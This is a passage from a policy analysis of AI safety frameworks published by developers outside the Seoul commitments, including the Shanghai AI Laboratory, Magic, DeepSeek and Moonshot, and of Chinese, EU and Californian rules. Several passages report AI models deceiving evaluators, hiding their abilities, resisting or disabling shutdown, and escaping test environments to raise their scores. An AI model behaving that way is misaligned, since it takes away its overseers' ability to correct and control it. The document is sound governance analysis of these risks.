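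The 2026 update has no comparable tally. The 2025 summary table gave a zone for each test, but the equivalent table in the update only lists and describes the tests. The abstract and introduction don't mention any model crossing a line either. Liu and colleagues put more of their effort into remedies. One training method reduced shifts in a model's opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36%, without weakening its general abilities. In another experiment, one set of AI agents attacked a computer system while a second set repaired it, over repeated rounds, which raised the share of flaws that the defenders fixed. Simple safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection against the habits it had picked up.

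Two of the 2025 results deserve less weight than they appear to have in the table. The test for uncontrolled AI research checked whether a model would appear to pursue its assigned objective while secretly pursuing another. That behaviour is worrying, but it is different from the ability to do AI research, so a model could pass the test and still be capable of improving its successors without supervision. Liu and colleagues list the same test under the more accurate name "deceptive alignment evaluation".

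The biological and chemical result was the least certain of the seven. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wrote that a firmer answer would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The update did not cover the area, and in the same year outside researchers judged Kimi K2.5 capable of helping someone build a weapon.

The persuasion result shows how little the zones constrain developers in practice. A yellow model requires controlled deployment, and most of the 18 models were yellow for persuasion. But developers had already published the weights of 13 models. Since only the other five were closed, at least some of the yellow models were open, and nobody could have controlled how people deployed them. The laboratory did not own these models and could not restrict them.

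The 2026 tests also help in judging the non-signatories, because six of the 13 models came from developers outside the Seoul list: two each from Alibaba and ByteDance, and one each from Moonshot and Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent are not known to have published any severe-risk policy, so the laboratory's report contains some of the few public tests of how their models behave in these areas.

### Version 2.0

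Version 1.5 updated the evaluations but left the framework unchanged. The laboratory and Concordia AI changed the rules in Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, dated July 2026. They probably launched it on 19 July at a forum on frontier AI and agents in Shanghai. Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that experts released several AI safety reports together at the forum.

Version 2.0 keeps the six stages, the two kinds of line and the three zones. The clearest change is to the red lines. The 2025 framework had separate ones for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Tse and colleagues' outline of version 2.0 lists red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control presumably covers the three earlier lines. Collusion, which the laboratory had been unable to place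 in a zone, is not on the list.

The new grouping is easier for a company to adopt because its headings are fewer and resemble the categories in Europe's Code of Practice. It could also hide differences, because a model that copies itself readily but shows no sign of deception would get a single verdict on loss of control.

Concordia AI itself pointed out that many of the procedures in version 2.0 assume that a developer keeps control of a model after release. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so those procedures don't fit their releases. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the companion framework of November 2026 to fill this gap.

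The companion adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, to the three from 2025. A society with good cybersecurity and routine checks on orders for synthetic DNA can absorb more risk, so the same model may be acceptable in one year and not in another. This is sensible, but it makes the threshold harder to define, because Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgment rather than a separate test for each dimension.

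Tse and colleagues also base the level of testing on comparison with competitors. They recommend the most intensive checks for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standard evaluations for one that equals them, and lighter measures for one well below them. Because small increases in risk can add up over many releases, they advise developers to review the threshold periodically.

The companion is weakest on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Concordia AI's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published the same month, suggest otherwise, because the model resisted shutdown far more often without its filters. A result from one model is not much evidence, but it is directly relevant to open weights.

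The laboratory has not published a set of zone results for version 2.0. Concordia AI runs a separate risk monitor. In an August 2026 headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold may not correspond to any line in the framework.

### A method without an owner

The framework covers nearly everything that the Seoul signatories promised to publish, including the point at which a developer should stop. But it appears to bind nobody, whereas a signatory's framework binds the company that wrote it. Concordia AI's newsletter quotes its purpose as a "guideline for general-purpose AI model developers", and the laboratory's page presents it as a way for teams to assess and rank risks consistently.

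The evaluation reports support this reading. The laboratory builds its own models, including the open Intern series. At the 2025 conference it announced SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model trained with an emphasis on safety. None of the laboratory's models is among the 18 tested in 2025 or the 13 tested in 2026. AI45Lab's list of publications consists of the framework and the two evaluation reports, and includes no decision about any of the laboratory's own releases.

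AI Frontiers calls the framework the laboratory's "own risk mitigation strategy", which might suggest that the laboratory applies it internally. It may well do so, but a public commitment would require the laboratory to say that it follows the framework, or to publish at least one assessment of a model it was about to release.

In December 2025, five months after the framework appeared, METR listed twelve organisations with frontier safety policies and did not include the laboratory. METR was counting companies, so it may have left the laboratory out because it is not a company, rather than because of any judgement about the framework.

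The laboratory is also probably not a frontier-capable developer. It is missing from CNAS's list of seven leading Chinese developers and from the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and it picked none of its own models when it set out to test the leading systems. It therefore had less to lose than DeepSeek or Moonshot from writing strict rules, because a rule that suspends the most dangerous models has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect to build one.

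### Whether the state arranged it

No government is known to have brokered this framework in the narrow sense of convening developers and obtaining it from them, as Britain and South Korea did with the Seoul commitments. The laboratory hadn't signed those commitments, so it faced no deadline under them. Zhou had proposed the framework's central idea a year earlier, and its co-author, Concordia AI, describes itself as an independent social enterprise.

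The case on the other side rests on the laboratory's close ties to the state. Zhou chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and one of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The laboratory belongs to a network of institutions called the China AI Safety and Development Association. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed at the 2025 conference that the government backs the network. The same official cited the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of thinking on frontier safety. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and a vice minister spoke at the session where Zhou announced the SafeWork projects, which include the framework.

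An institute in this position can tell what would please its sponsors without a formal request. But official approval after the fact doesn't prove there was an official order, and the detailed content draws heavily on foreign practice. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and took the split between uplift and autonomy from Google. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese risk evaluations were converging with British and American ones in subject and method.

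The framework is best described as one that no government brokered, although the laboratory that wrote it was never independent of government. It is also weak evidence that competitors copy each other, because the laboratory doesn't compete with OpenAI or Google for customers the way DeepSeek does, and its co-author was an intermediary whose job is to know what foreign frameworks contain.

### Developers known to have used it

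The laboratory has applied the framework to other developers' models, and two companies have also visibly used it. One is DeepSeek, whose policy takes its red-line categories from version 2.0. The headings of version 2.0 match DeepSeek's four risk areas, and both documents omit radiological and nuclear risks.

The other is Z.ai. Three of its staff helped write the companion framework, which adopts the red and yellow lines of version 2.0. The companion cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published a framework in July 2026. The companion isn't quite a substitute, because it advises developers in general and includes no promise about Z.ai's next model.

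The laboratory has tested models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent, but no public document shows that these companies, Baidu or StepFun use the framework. A Tsinghua University website's entry for the 2025 report describes the work as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any of them.

Both known users of the framework had worked directly with Concordia AI, Z.ai as a co-author and DeepSeek as a paying client that Concordia AI evaluated. Although the framework has been freely available since July 2025, no developer without a known working relationship of this kind has visibly adopted it.

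## Developers outside China that did not sign in 2024

The Shanghai framework is the earliest from a developer that has never signed the Seoul commitments. Nearly a year before it appeared, Magic, a small Californian start-up that builds AI for programming, already had an AGI Readiness Policy but had not yet signed the commitments. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

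Magic's safety policy probably restricted little when the company wrote it. Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”* reported that the company had raised $100 million from two investors but had not released a product. CapitalG's *Magic*, a page by another of its investors, calls it a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose as well as a profit motive) dedicated to safely deploying superhuman AI. With that aim, its founders might have written a safety policy regardless of what their competitors did.

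### Whether the policy came before the pledge

METR's first survey of safety frameworks, published in August 2024, compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentions Magic's in a footnote as also relevant. Magic didn't appear on the British government's list until 7 February 2025, according to MLex, so its policy was public at least five months before that.

Magic may have agreed to the commitments before the government updated its list, but there is no known public record of this. It is also unclear from the footnote whether Magic wrote its policy before or after the Seoul summit in May 2024. If it was after, Magic's staff could have read the commitments and decided to meet some of them without signing.

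No known law required Magic to write its policy either. Europe's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, both date from 2025. On the available evidence, Magic is the clearest early case of a company writing a safety framework without a summit pledge.

### What Magic promised

Magic tied its policy to LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of competitive programming problems, and to its own private coding tests. METR quotes the policy's main conditions.

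| Situation | What Magic promised to do |
|---|---|
| A model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run | Add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before substantial further development or public release |
| Those tests are not ready when a model passes the threshold | Halt further development until they are |
| Magic wants to release a model that exceeds the current frontier in coding | Test it for dangerous capabilities and put sufficient protections in place first |
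| The risk in any area passes a red line | Apply safeguards and, in the worst case, delay or pause development until it has mitigated or contained the capability |

Magic's tests were to cover cyberattacks, automated AI research, autonomous replication and, potentially, biological weapons. Magic described a worrying level of ability in each. For cyberattacks, one example was a model that cuts an expert's cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by a factor of at least ten. For replication, it was a model that could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make unlimited copies of itself.

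These descriptions are more specific than DeepSeek's red lines, at least as the press has reported them, but Magic called its descriptions illustrative and had not yet written the detailed tests for whether a model met them. The policy therefore committed Magic to finishing a framework and set a penalty if it was late.

Magic also made its engineering team responsible for telling the company's leaders and board as soon as a model passed the coding thresholds. A named member of staff would report to the board every quarter on the models' scores and on progress in carrying out the policy.

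METR looks for nine common elements in safety frameworks and found seven in Magic's, more than in those of xAI, Naver, Nvidia or Cohere. It found no plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, for instance by retraining it not to refuse, and no conditions for halting deployment. METR was perhaps a little strict about the deployment conditions, since its 2024 footnote had described Magic's policy as including a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before testing them.

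### A fixed threshold two years later

In 2024, a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench was close to the best any company could achieve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model that summer, scored 48.8% on problems from April and May. By 1 September 2026, the top score in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* ranking was 90.52%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models because the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

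Even small models now pass Magic's 50% threshold. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model scored 67.87% after four days of extra training on 48 chips. Before that training, the model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, had scored 60.79%. The three sources used different sets of problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but any coding model Magic could sell today would almost certainly exceed 50%.

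A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter as the field advances, whereas DeepSeek's tiers become looser as rivals publish stronger models. A fixed threshold can eventually cover models that pose little danger, so Magic could raise its figure if public evidence showed that models above it could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board would have to approve the change, with advice from outside experts on security and AI safety.

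In December 2025 METR was still quoting Magic's promise to develop the detailed tests. This suggests Magic had not published the tests by then, more than a year after it made the promise.

### METR's possible influence

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Magic's four risk areas are the same four that METR found across the leading companies' documents in its August 2024 survey. Magic could have taken them from those companies, from METR, or from conversations among researchers familiar with both.

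METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the organisation had continued to help AI companies develop their policies, but doesn't name the companies. No known document says that METR helped Magic.

The wording isn't conclusive. Magic was concerned about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and a threshold in Anthropic's policy uses almost the same phrase. Magic can't have copied it from the version METR quotes, which is later than Magic's own policy. Anthropic may have borrowed the phrase from Magic, or both may have found it elsewhere.

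Magic is less likely to have borrowed the coding trigger. METR notes that most companies don't rely heavily on benchmark scores. Magic and xAI are the exceptions, and xAI published its framework after Magic did. Magic seems to have taken a common list of dangers and paired it with a test that suited a coding company.

### Other developers off the list

Several other developers outside China are missing from the British government's list. They include the American start-ups Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence, as well as Apple, the Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit in Seattle) and LG AI Research in South Korea. None of them appears in METR's index of published frameworks, but that index is organised around the Seoul commitments and could easily omit a document from a developer that never signed.

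METR's December 2025 survey was meant to cover AI developers in general, and all twelve companies it found with a safety framework were Seoul signatories. It left out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it may have missed others. Still, this is reasonable evidence that non-signatories in any country rarely published frameworks, and that the lack of published frameworks from DeepSeek and Alibaba at the time was not specific to Chinese companies.

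Signatories and non-signatories are harder to compare among developers that could build frontier models. None of the six qualified for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and the only two non-signatories that did, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. By the index's measure, every frontier-capable developer outside China had already signed, which leaves no good comparison group. One of the six might also have published a framework during 2026. If an American company did so, it may have been responding to California's law, so the framework would be weak evidence of voluntary imitation.

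Magic is therefore the only case from outside China to compare with the Chinese ones. The table lists the known framework-like documents from developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments when they published them.

| Developer | Policy | Date | Legal duty | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By August 2024 | None known | No confirmed role for METR |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | None known | Concordia AI, as co-author |
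| Moonshot AI | Limit on hacking ability in open weights | October 2026 | None known | None known |
| DeepSeek | Systemic risk management policy | December 2026 | None known, though the wording follows an EU code | Concordia AI, as co-author of the red-line categories and paid evaluator |

Of the four, only Magic later joined the list. The two with leading models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published over two years after it.

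### A template for developers below the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template with blanks for a company to fill in, is built on the same approach as Magic's, with tests that take few resources now and more demanding ones later. METR describes its drafts as illustrations, not recommendations. The template cites a paper from December 2024, so Magic cannot have worked from this version.

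Under the template, a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set limits on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming. The limits are somewhat lower than the best scores of early 2024.
- It also scores below set limits on inexpensive tests related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

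If any of these fails, a stricter set of rules takes effect immediately. Until then, the developer publishes its scores with each release. It also estimates how much more computing power it would take to reach the limits and discusses the estimate with an outside auditor every three to six months.

Suppose a laboratory sets its LiveCodeBench limit at 45% and its current model scores 30%. It predicts that a model trained with three times the computing power will score 42%, and one trained with five times will score 50%. It can build the first model and release it after the less demanding tests. If it plans to build the second, it has to warn its staff that the stricter rules are coming, which gives them time to prepare the more demanding tests. If that model then scores 50%, the stricter rules apply even if it has very little knowledge of biology or hacking.

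The developer must now test directly for dangerous abilities and make a serious effort to get the model to succeed. It repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times as much effective computing power as the last one tested. Before it trains a larger model, an outside organisation must approve a written argument that the model won't cross a dangerous threshold without suitable safeguards. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is adequate, it stops frontier development until it can.

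METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger and that these later rules may not be enough for the most advanced developers.

The suggested limits also look dated, for the same reason as Magic's threshold. A developer that kept to 2024 scores would leave the lighter stage almost at once, while one that raised the limits whenever the field advanced might never leave it.

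### Whether a small laboratory can wait

One can reasonably argue that a small laboratory doesn't need a full framework yet. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can require specialists and trials with human participants. Spending money on those tests would probably add little safety if the model is plainly weaker than others that anyone can use.

G42, a signatory in the United Arab Emirates, has a rule based on this idea. It presumes that its model is below a dangerous threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that testers have found to be definitely below that threshold. This lets a small developer rely on tests that a larger one has already paid for. Unlike DeepSeek's lowest tier, the rule requires a tested reference model.

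Open weights strengthen one part of the argument for waiting, since outside researchers can examine the model. But they also make a late policy much less useful, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. METR's template relies partly on protecting weights from theft and has no separate rule for a laboratory that intends to publish them. Such a laboratory would have to add one, such as keeping the weights private as soon as a model passes any of the early limits.

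The main argument against waiting to adopt a safety policy is that the policy can be conditional. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that companies needn't agree that major risks are imminent, only on what they would do if certain abilities appeared. A laboratory that considers its models harmless can therefore commit to strict rules with little immediate effect on its work, so the weakness of its current models is a poor excuse for refusing.

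A developer that waits until rules are needed may also not have time to write them. Moonshot's hacking scores more than doubled in just over three months, so a developer that retested only every six months could have missed the whole increase. DeepSeek released the weights of V4.1-Flash before publishing a policy to apply to them.

Magic's halting clause was meant to stop development if a model became capable before the tests were ready, so the company's delay in preparing them would hold up its own work. A laboratory with no policy could be just as unprepared and still release the model.

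## Government rules and pledges that reached the non-signatories

Developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments still had to deal with governments, and some had a chance to join. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doesn't name the companies, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, so at least one of those approached did not sign there.

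Governments have since used rules and pledges to reach developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments. Of the measures in the table, only a California law clearly requires a company to publish a safety framework, and it may not yet cover any of these developers.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | Force | Published framework required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA commitments (December 2024, revised July 2025) | Seventeen Chinese companies in the first round | Voluntary pledge | No |
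| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Chinese companies, universities and research institutes | Binding | None reported |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Developers, providers and users of AI in China | Guidance | None reported |
| State-linked safety tests | Chinese companies that register | Voluntary | No |
| Draft export controls (October 2026) | Chinese exporters of listed technologies | Draft, but some registration is already compulsory | None reported |
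| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Binding law with a voluntary code | Under the Code, a framework for the regulator and sometimes a public summary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above set levels of computing power and revenue | Binding | Yes |

### The Chinese industry pledge

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and fourteen other companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) commitments in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments.

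Singer found that parts of the Chinese pledge match the Seoul commitments word for word and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired it. The companies promise to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and can't do, and make people inside the company responsible for security. The pledge goes further than Seoul on protecting data and critical infrastructure. It also includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects, which matters to DeepSeek in particular.

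However, the Chinese pledge lacks Seoul's emphasis on red lines and on what a company will do when a model crosses one. A company can therefore keep the pledge without deciding when it would hold a model back. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to lift the economy and was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown.

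The pledge is voluntary, but the ministry's backing gives companies a reason to take it seriously. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced a "self-discipline" pledge and recommendations that, according to Singer, became a basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company signing in 2024 could reasonably have expected the new pledge to shape regulation too.

Singer hoped the Chinese pledge would lead more companies to sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed that month, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not. For those three, the domestic pledge looks more like a substitute for the Seoul commitments than a first step towards signing them.

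The organisers renewed the pledge in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a state-backed network that includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Frontiers describes the changes as slight, with a little more on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek joined this second round. AI Frontiers, writing about the 2025 conference, calls it "conspicuously absent", while the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, based on evidence collected until June 2026, lists it under the revised commitments. DeepSeek may have joined after the conference, or the institute may have carried its name over from the first round. The safest reading is that DeepSeek signed the first round in December 2024 and was missing when the revised version came out. Even if it signed that version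 later, the revisions were too small to explain the detailed policy it published in December 2026.

### Ethics committees

The ethics review measures of April 2026 are binding. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase.

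An organisation can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre can't do both. Much still depends on standards that CAICT and a state standards institute plan to write on how to assess ethical risks, how committees should work, and what skills reviewers need.

These measures may help explain why DeepSeek has an ethics committee, but not why it gave the committee the final say on its most capable open weights or why it told the public. The newsletter's account mentions no duty to publish a committee's decisions. Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and other Chinese developers should have committees too, but the public knows almost nothing about what they review.

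### The national governance framework

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework covers nearly every kind of AI risk, from biased data to household robots, and includes guidelines for people who develop, deploy or use AI.

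It covers severe risks at length, and one of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. The committee warns that models may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that escaped a test environment and entered real systems to get a better score. The preface adds that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads.

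The committee also sees different weaknesses in open and closed models. Users can remove or bypass the protections on an open model, and the developer cannot fix every copy. The developer of a closed model designs its safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly check them.

The committee takes a different approach to thresholds from Seoul's, grading risk by how intelligent an AI system is, where people use it and how widely. This suits a regulator deciding how closely to watch a medical chatbot, but is less useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since the developer can't know where people will run them.

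The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous version was not binding, though it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The stated first priority of Version 3.0 is still to promote innovation. It gives DeepSeek or Alibaba a good idea of the regulator's concerns but requires little of them in response.

### State testing

CAICT also tests models, and in July 2025 it released results from its assessments of coding models. They covered 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports the grades.

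| CAICT's risk grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 were therefore medium or high risk. But CAICT kept most results anonymous, so readers usually can't tell which company needs to improve. In another test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. The American and British governments named the models they tested, which put more pressure on DeepSeek and Moonshot to respond.

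In one of the few results that name a model, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of "content security risk". This is closer to what Chinese regulators usually look for than R1's separate weakness to jailbreaks is.

CAICT invited companies to take part in the 2026 round but did not require it, so a company that expects a bad grade can presumably decline. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

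The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to be a stricter examiner. But in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can legally require Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu to submit a model before release. There is also little sign that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The lab builds its own models too, so it would be judging competitors.

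### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export rules that bear more directly on releasing weights. Their draft list covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that exporters could not sell 14 of the 40 abroad and would face restrictions on the other 26.

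The draft aims both to keep valuable or secret technology in China and to prevent misuse. It would ban exports of the core technology in large models trained on important sensitive state data, and in agents that serve national defence or critical information systems. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws.

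After President Xi Jinping's speech at the July conference in Shanghai, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, wondered whether talk of export controls reflected worries about alignment or about know-how leaking abroad. The later draft suggests that Beijing worries about both, and that misuse concerns it more than alignment.

Beijing's AI export controls appear fairly lenient toward open-weight developers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would get simplified licences, and foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

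The Chinese government has reasons to regulate open-weight models lightly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that free models may win China goodwill, bring customers to its cloud services, and put pressure on expensive American rivals.

Still, some exporters had to register overseas transfers from the day the draft appeared, while the government was still consulting on it. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports an announcement from an account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Only one of the two companies signed the Seoul commitments.

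The state could one day ask for safety tests at registration, though there are no reports that it does so now. A general-purpose model that writes working exploits would be a difficult case. Its developer would presumably call it an open-source release and apply for the simplified licence, while an official might see a tool for finding software flaws. Moonshot's limit on Kimi's hacking ability would strengthen the developer's argument.

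### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and putting a model's weights online for download there counts as offering the model. The Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, into compliance.

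What a developer has to do depends on its licence and on how much computing power went into training.

| Type of model | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Open licence, below the compute threshold | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Other licence, below the threshold | The same, plus technical documentation and, for a foreign company, a representative in the EU |
| Any licence, above the threshold | All of the above, plus model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |

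DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify as open. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because it requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such conditions. The two developers may therefore have different duties, even though both publish their weights.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

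*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. A model with 60 billion parameters per token would reach the threshold after about 28 trillion tokens. Some of the larger Chinese flagships of 2026 may well be above it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

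Developers above the threshold can show that they comply by using the Code of Practice, which covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and manipulation. A company that signs must write a safety framework and submit it to the Commission's AI Office. The company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so even a company that follows the Code in full may not have a public framework.

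The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### Whom California's law covers

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, much as the Seoul signatories voluntarily agreed to do. Developers must follow their frameworks and review them every year. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

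To meet the definition, a developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A developer that meets only the compute test doesn't need a framework, but it must still publish a report with each new frontier model.

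Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu easily meet the revenue threshold. It is unclear whether they meet the compute threshold, because Chinese developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold. Restrictions on American chips make training runs of that size harder in China, but Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

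If Chinese training runs grow enough, the law would cover the big companies before most start-ups. None of those four has a known framework. The law has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definition doesn't depend on where a developer is based. Collecting a penalty from a company with no business in California could be difficult.

### Safety as a compliance duty

The best account of how Chinese developers see these rules comes from reports by three contributors who attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, published by the Asia Society, an American non-profit. One contributor, Alvin Wang Graylin, found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. The laboratories largely did not prioritize loss of control, although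 some safety institutions were paying more attention to it.

Graylin's evidence comes from conversations with people he mostly doesn't name, some of whom had a stake in what they told him. Several argued that American limits on chips make AI less safe because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits a company that wants more chips. The basic finding is still credible because it fits the published record, in which Chinese developers seldom report safety results that nobody requires.

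DeepSeek is a partial exception. Within five months of the conference, it paid for an outside assessment of severe risks and published a policy that covers loss of control. Its priorities may have changed, or it may have been preparing for rules it expected. It also has an unusually close tie to the state, which now owns part of the company, according to Graylin.

Some would say it is no great problem if a company treats safety as a matter of legal compliance, because regulation can do the job of a voluntary framework better. A law applies to companies that would never volunteer, and a company can't withdraw from it when a competitor pulls ahead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line. It also says that these four and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks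 as American and European legal deadlines approached. Western frameworks are therefore becoming partly legal documents, and it would be odd to fault a Chinese company for waiting for its own regulator.

This argument holds only if the regulator addresses the same risks. Graylin found that the Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and on whether AI-generated content follows state rules, with little attention to weapons. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. In April 2026, five agencies issued binding rules on AI companions, with detailed provisions on age-specific modes for minors and parental consent for children under 14. These rules are sensible, but a developer could follow all of them without testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

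Triolo thinks the emphasis is changing. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, used to refer mostly to public safety and social stability. At the 2026 conference, Triolo heard more about loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, and regarded President Xi's remarks on safety as groundbreaking. Other documents also suggest this change. A central government white paper described by AI Safety in China warned about combining AI with dual-use chemicals, apparently a first for a policy document at that level. The September governance framework later discussed loss of control at length.

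So far, though, most of this attention has gone into speeches and guidance. The export controls would address one severe risk, AI-generated malware, in law, but only for technology leaving China and only once they are final. If laboratories do little more than the binding rules require, they probably won't test for whatever the rules leave out. The Future of Life Institute calls deferring to government in this way "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

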